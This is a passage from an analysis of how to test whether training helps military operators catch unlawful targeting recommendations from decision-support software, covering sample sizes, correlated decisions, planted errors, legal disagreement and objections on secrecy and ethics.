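where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with training. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

| Fall to detect | Decisions needed in each group | Expected cases, untrained and trained |
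|---|---|---|
| Violations fall from 2% to 1% of decisions | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| Violations fall from 0.2% to 0.1% of decisions | about 23,500 | 47 and 24 |
| Approvals of planted unlawful recommendations fall from 60% to 40% | about 95 | 57 and 38 |

The comparisons in the first two rows require very different numbers of decisions but almost the same number of violations. Researchers learn about a rare event mostly from the times it happens, so the rarer it is, the more decisions they need to observe. The second comparison would need about 47,000 decisions in all, more than three times the 13,629 munitions that American forces had used against Iran by May. A government that relied on wartime data might therefore never learn whether its training had halved a low rate of violations.

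The third row shows why planted errors are useful. The organisers don't have to wait for the software to recommend something unlawful, because they already know which recommendations are unlawful. However, they measure only how often operators miss such recommendations, not how often violations occur. To estimate how often violations occur, they would also need to know how many unlawful recommendations the software makes in real use.

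All these numbers assume that each decision is independent, which is rarely true when one person makes many of them. An operator who never looks at the date of a database entry will approve every outdated target, so the tenth such mistake tells researchers little that the first did not. If *m* is the number of decisions per person and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same person, researchers need

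1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

times as many decisions. Suppose that 23 operators make 100 decisions each and that *r* is 0.05. The multiplier is 5.95, so their 2,300 decisions contain only as much information as about 390 independent ones.

The test with planted errors is still manageable. If each operator sees ten unlawful recommendations and *r* is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each group needs 266 decisions on unlawful recommendations instead of 95. That takes 27 operators per group, or 54 in total. A pilot study could replace the guess about *r* with a measurement.

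The Army would need more people if it randomly assigned whole teams instead of individuals, since teammates share habits and supervisors. It would also need varied cases, because a result from showing one picture of a bus 500 times might apply only to that picture. Even so, a test with one or two hundred operators would be small compared with an exercise like Project Convergence.

### Objections to such a test

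Lawyers disagree about proportionality, so one panel might fail an operator for an answer that another would accept. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four military planners to grade the same answers and found only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means they agree about 71 percent of the time. The planners were checking written requirements, and lawyers weighing civilian lives against military advantage could easily disagree more.

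The organisers could ask nine lawyers to assess each case separately and use only the cases on which at least eight agree. A few wrong labels would then do limited damage. Suppose that a tenth of the cases labelled unlawful are really lawful, and that both groups approve 80 percent of lawful recommendations. A true fall in approval of unlawful recommendations from 60 to 40 percent would appear as a fall from 62 to 44 percent, and the test would need about a quarter more decisions to detect it. An error that all the lawyers share is more serious. If they all work for the same military and take the same generous view of military advantage, testing more operators will not correct the error, so the panel should include lawyers from outside that military.

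This leaves out the hardest proportionality cases, so a good result would not show that operators handle them well. The organisers could still include these cases and count how many operators ask a legal adviser, which may be the best thing they can do when lawyers are divided.

Secrecy is a better reason to limit what a government publishes than to avoid the test. An enemy who knew that operators seldom check old database entries might exploit that, but would learn much less from the overall percentage of unlawful recommendations that operators approved. The Air Force has already published an unflattering result from one experiment, in which fewer than half of its planners' options were workable. DASH also shows that companies and allies can take part when an exercise uses unclassified data, although unfamiliar data make the results less realistic. For a test on the real system, auditors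 with security clearances could approve the plan in advance and confirm that the published figures included every operator who took part, though outsiders would still have to trust the auditors.

The ethical objection is that some operators would work without a course that might save lives. If they are choosing real targets, that is a strong reason not to delay their training for an experiment. The Army could avoid the problem by running the test before operators are assigned to live work, or by comparing the standard course with a longer one that includes practice with software failures. The course also might not help, because a few hours with software that performs perfectly could make people trust it too much. When there are too few instructors to train everyone at once, some operators have to wait anyway. Using a lottery to decide who trains first would not lengthen the average wait,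 and if early results showed a large benefit, the Army could shorten the wait by bringing in more instructors.
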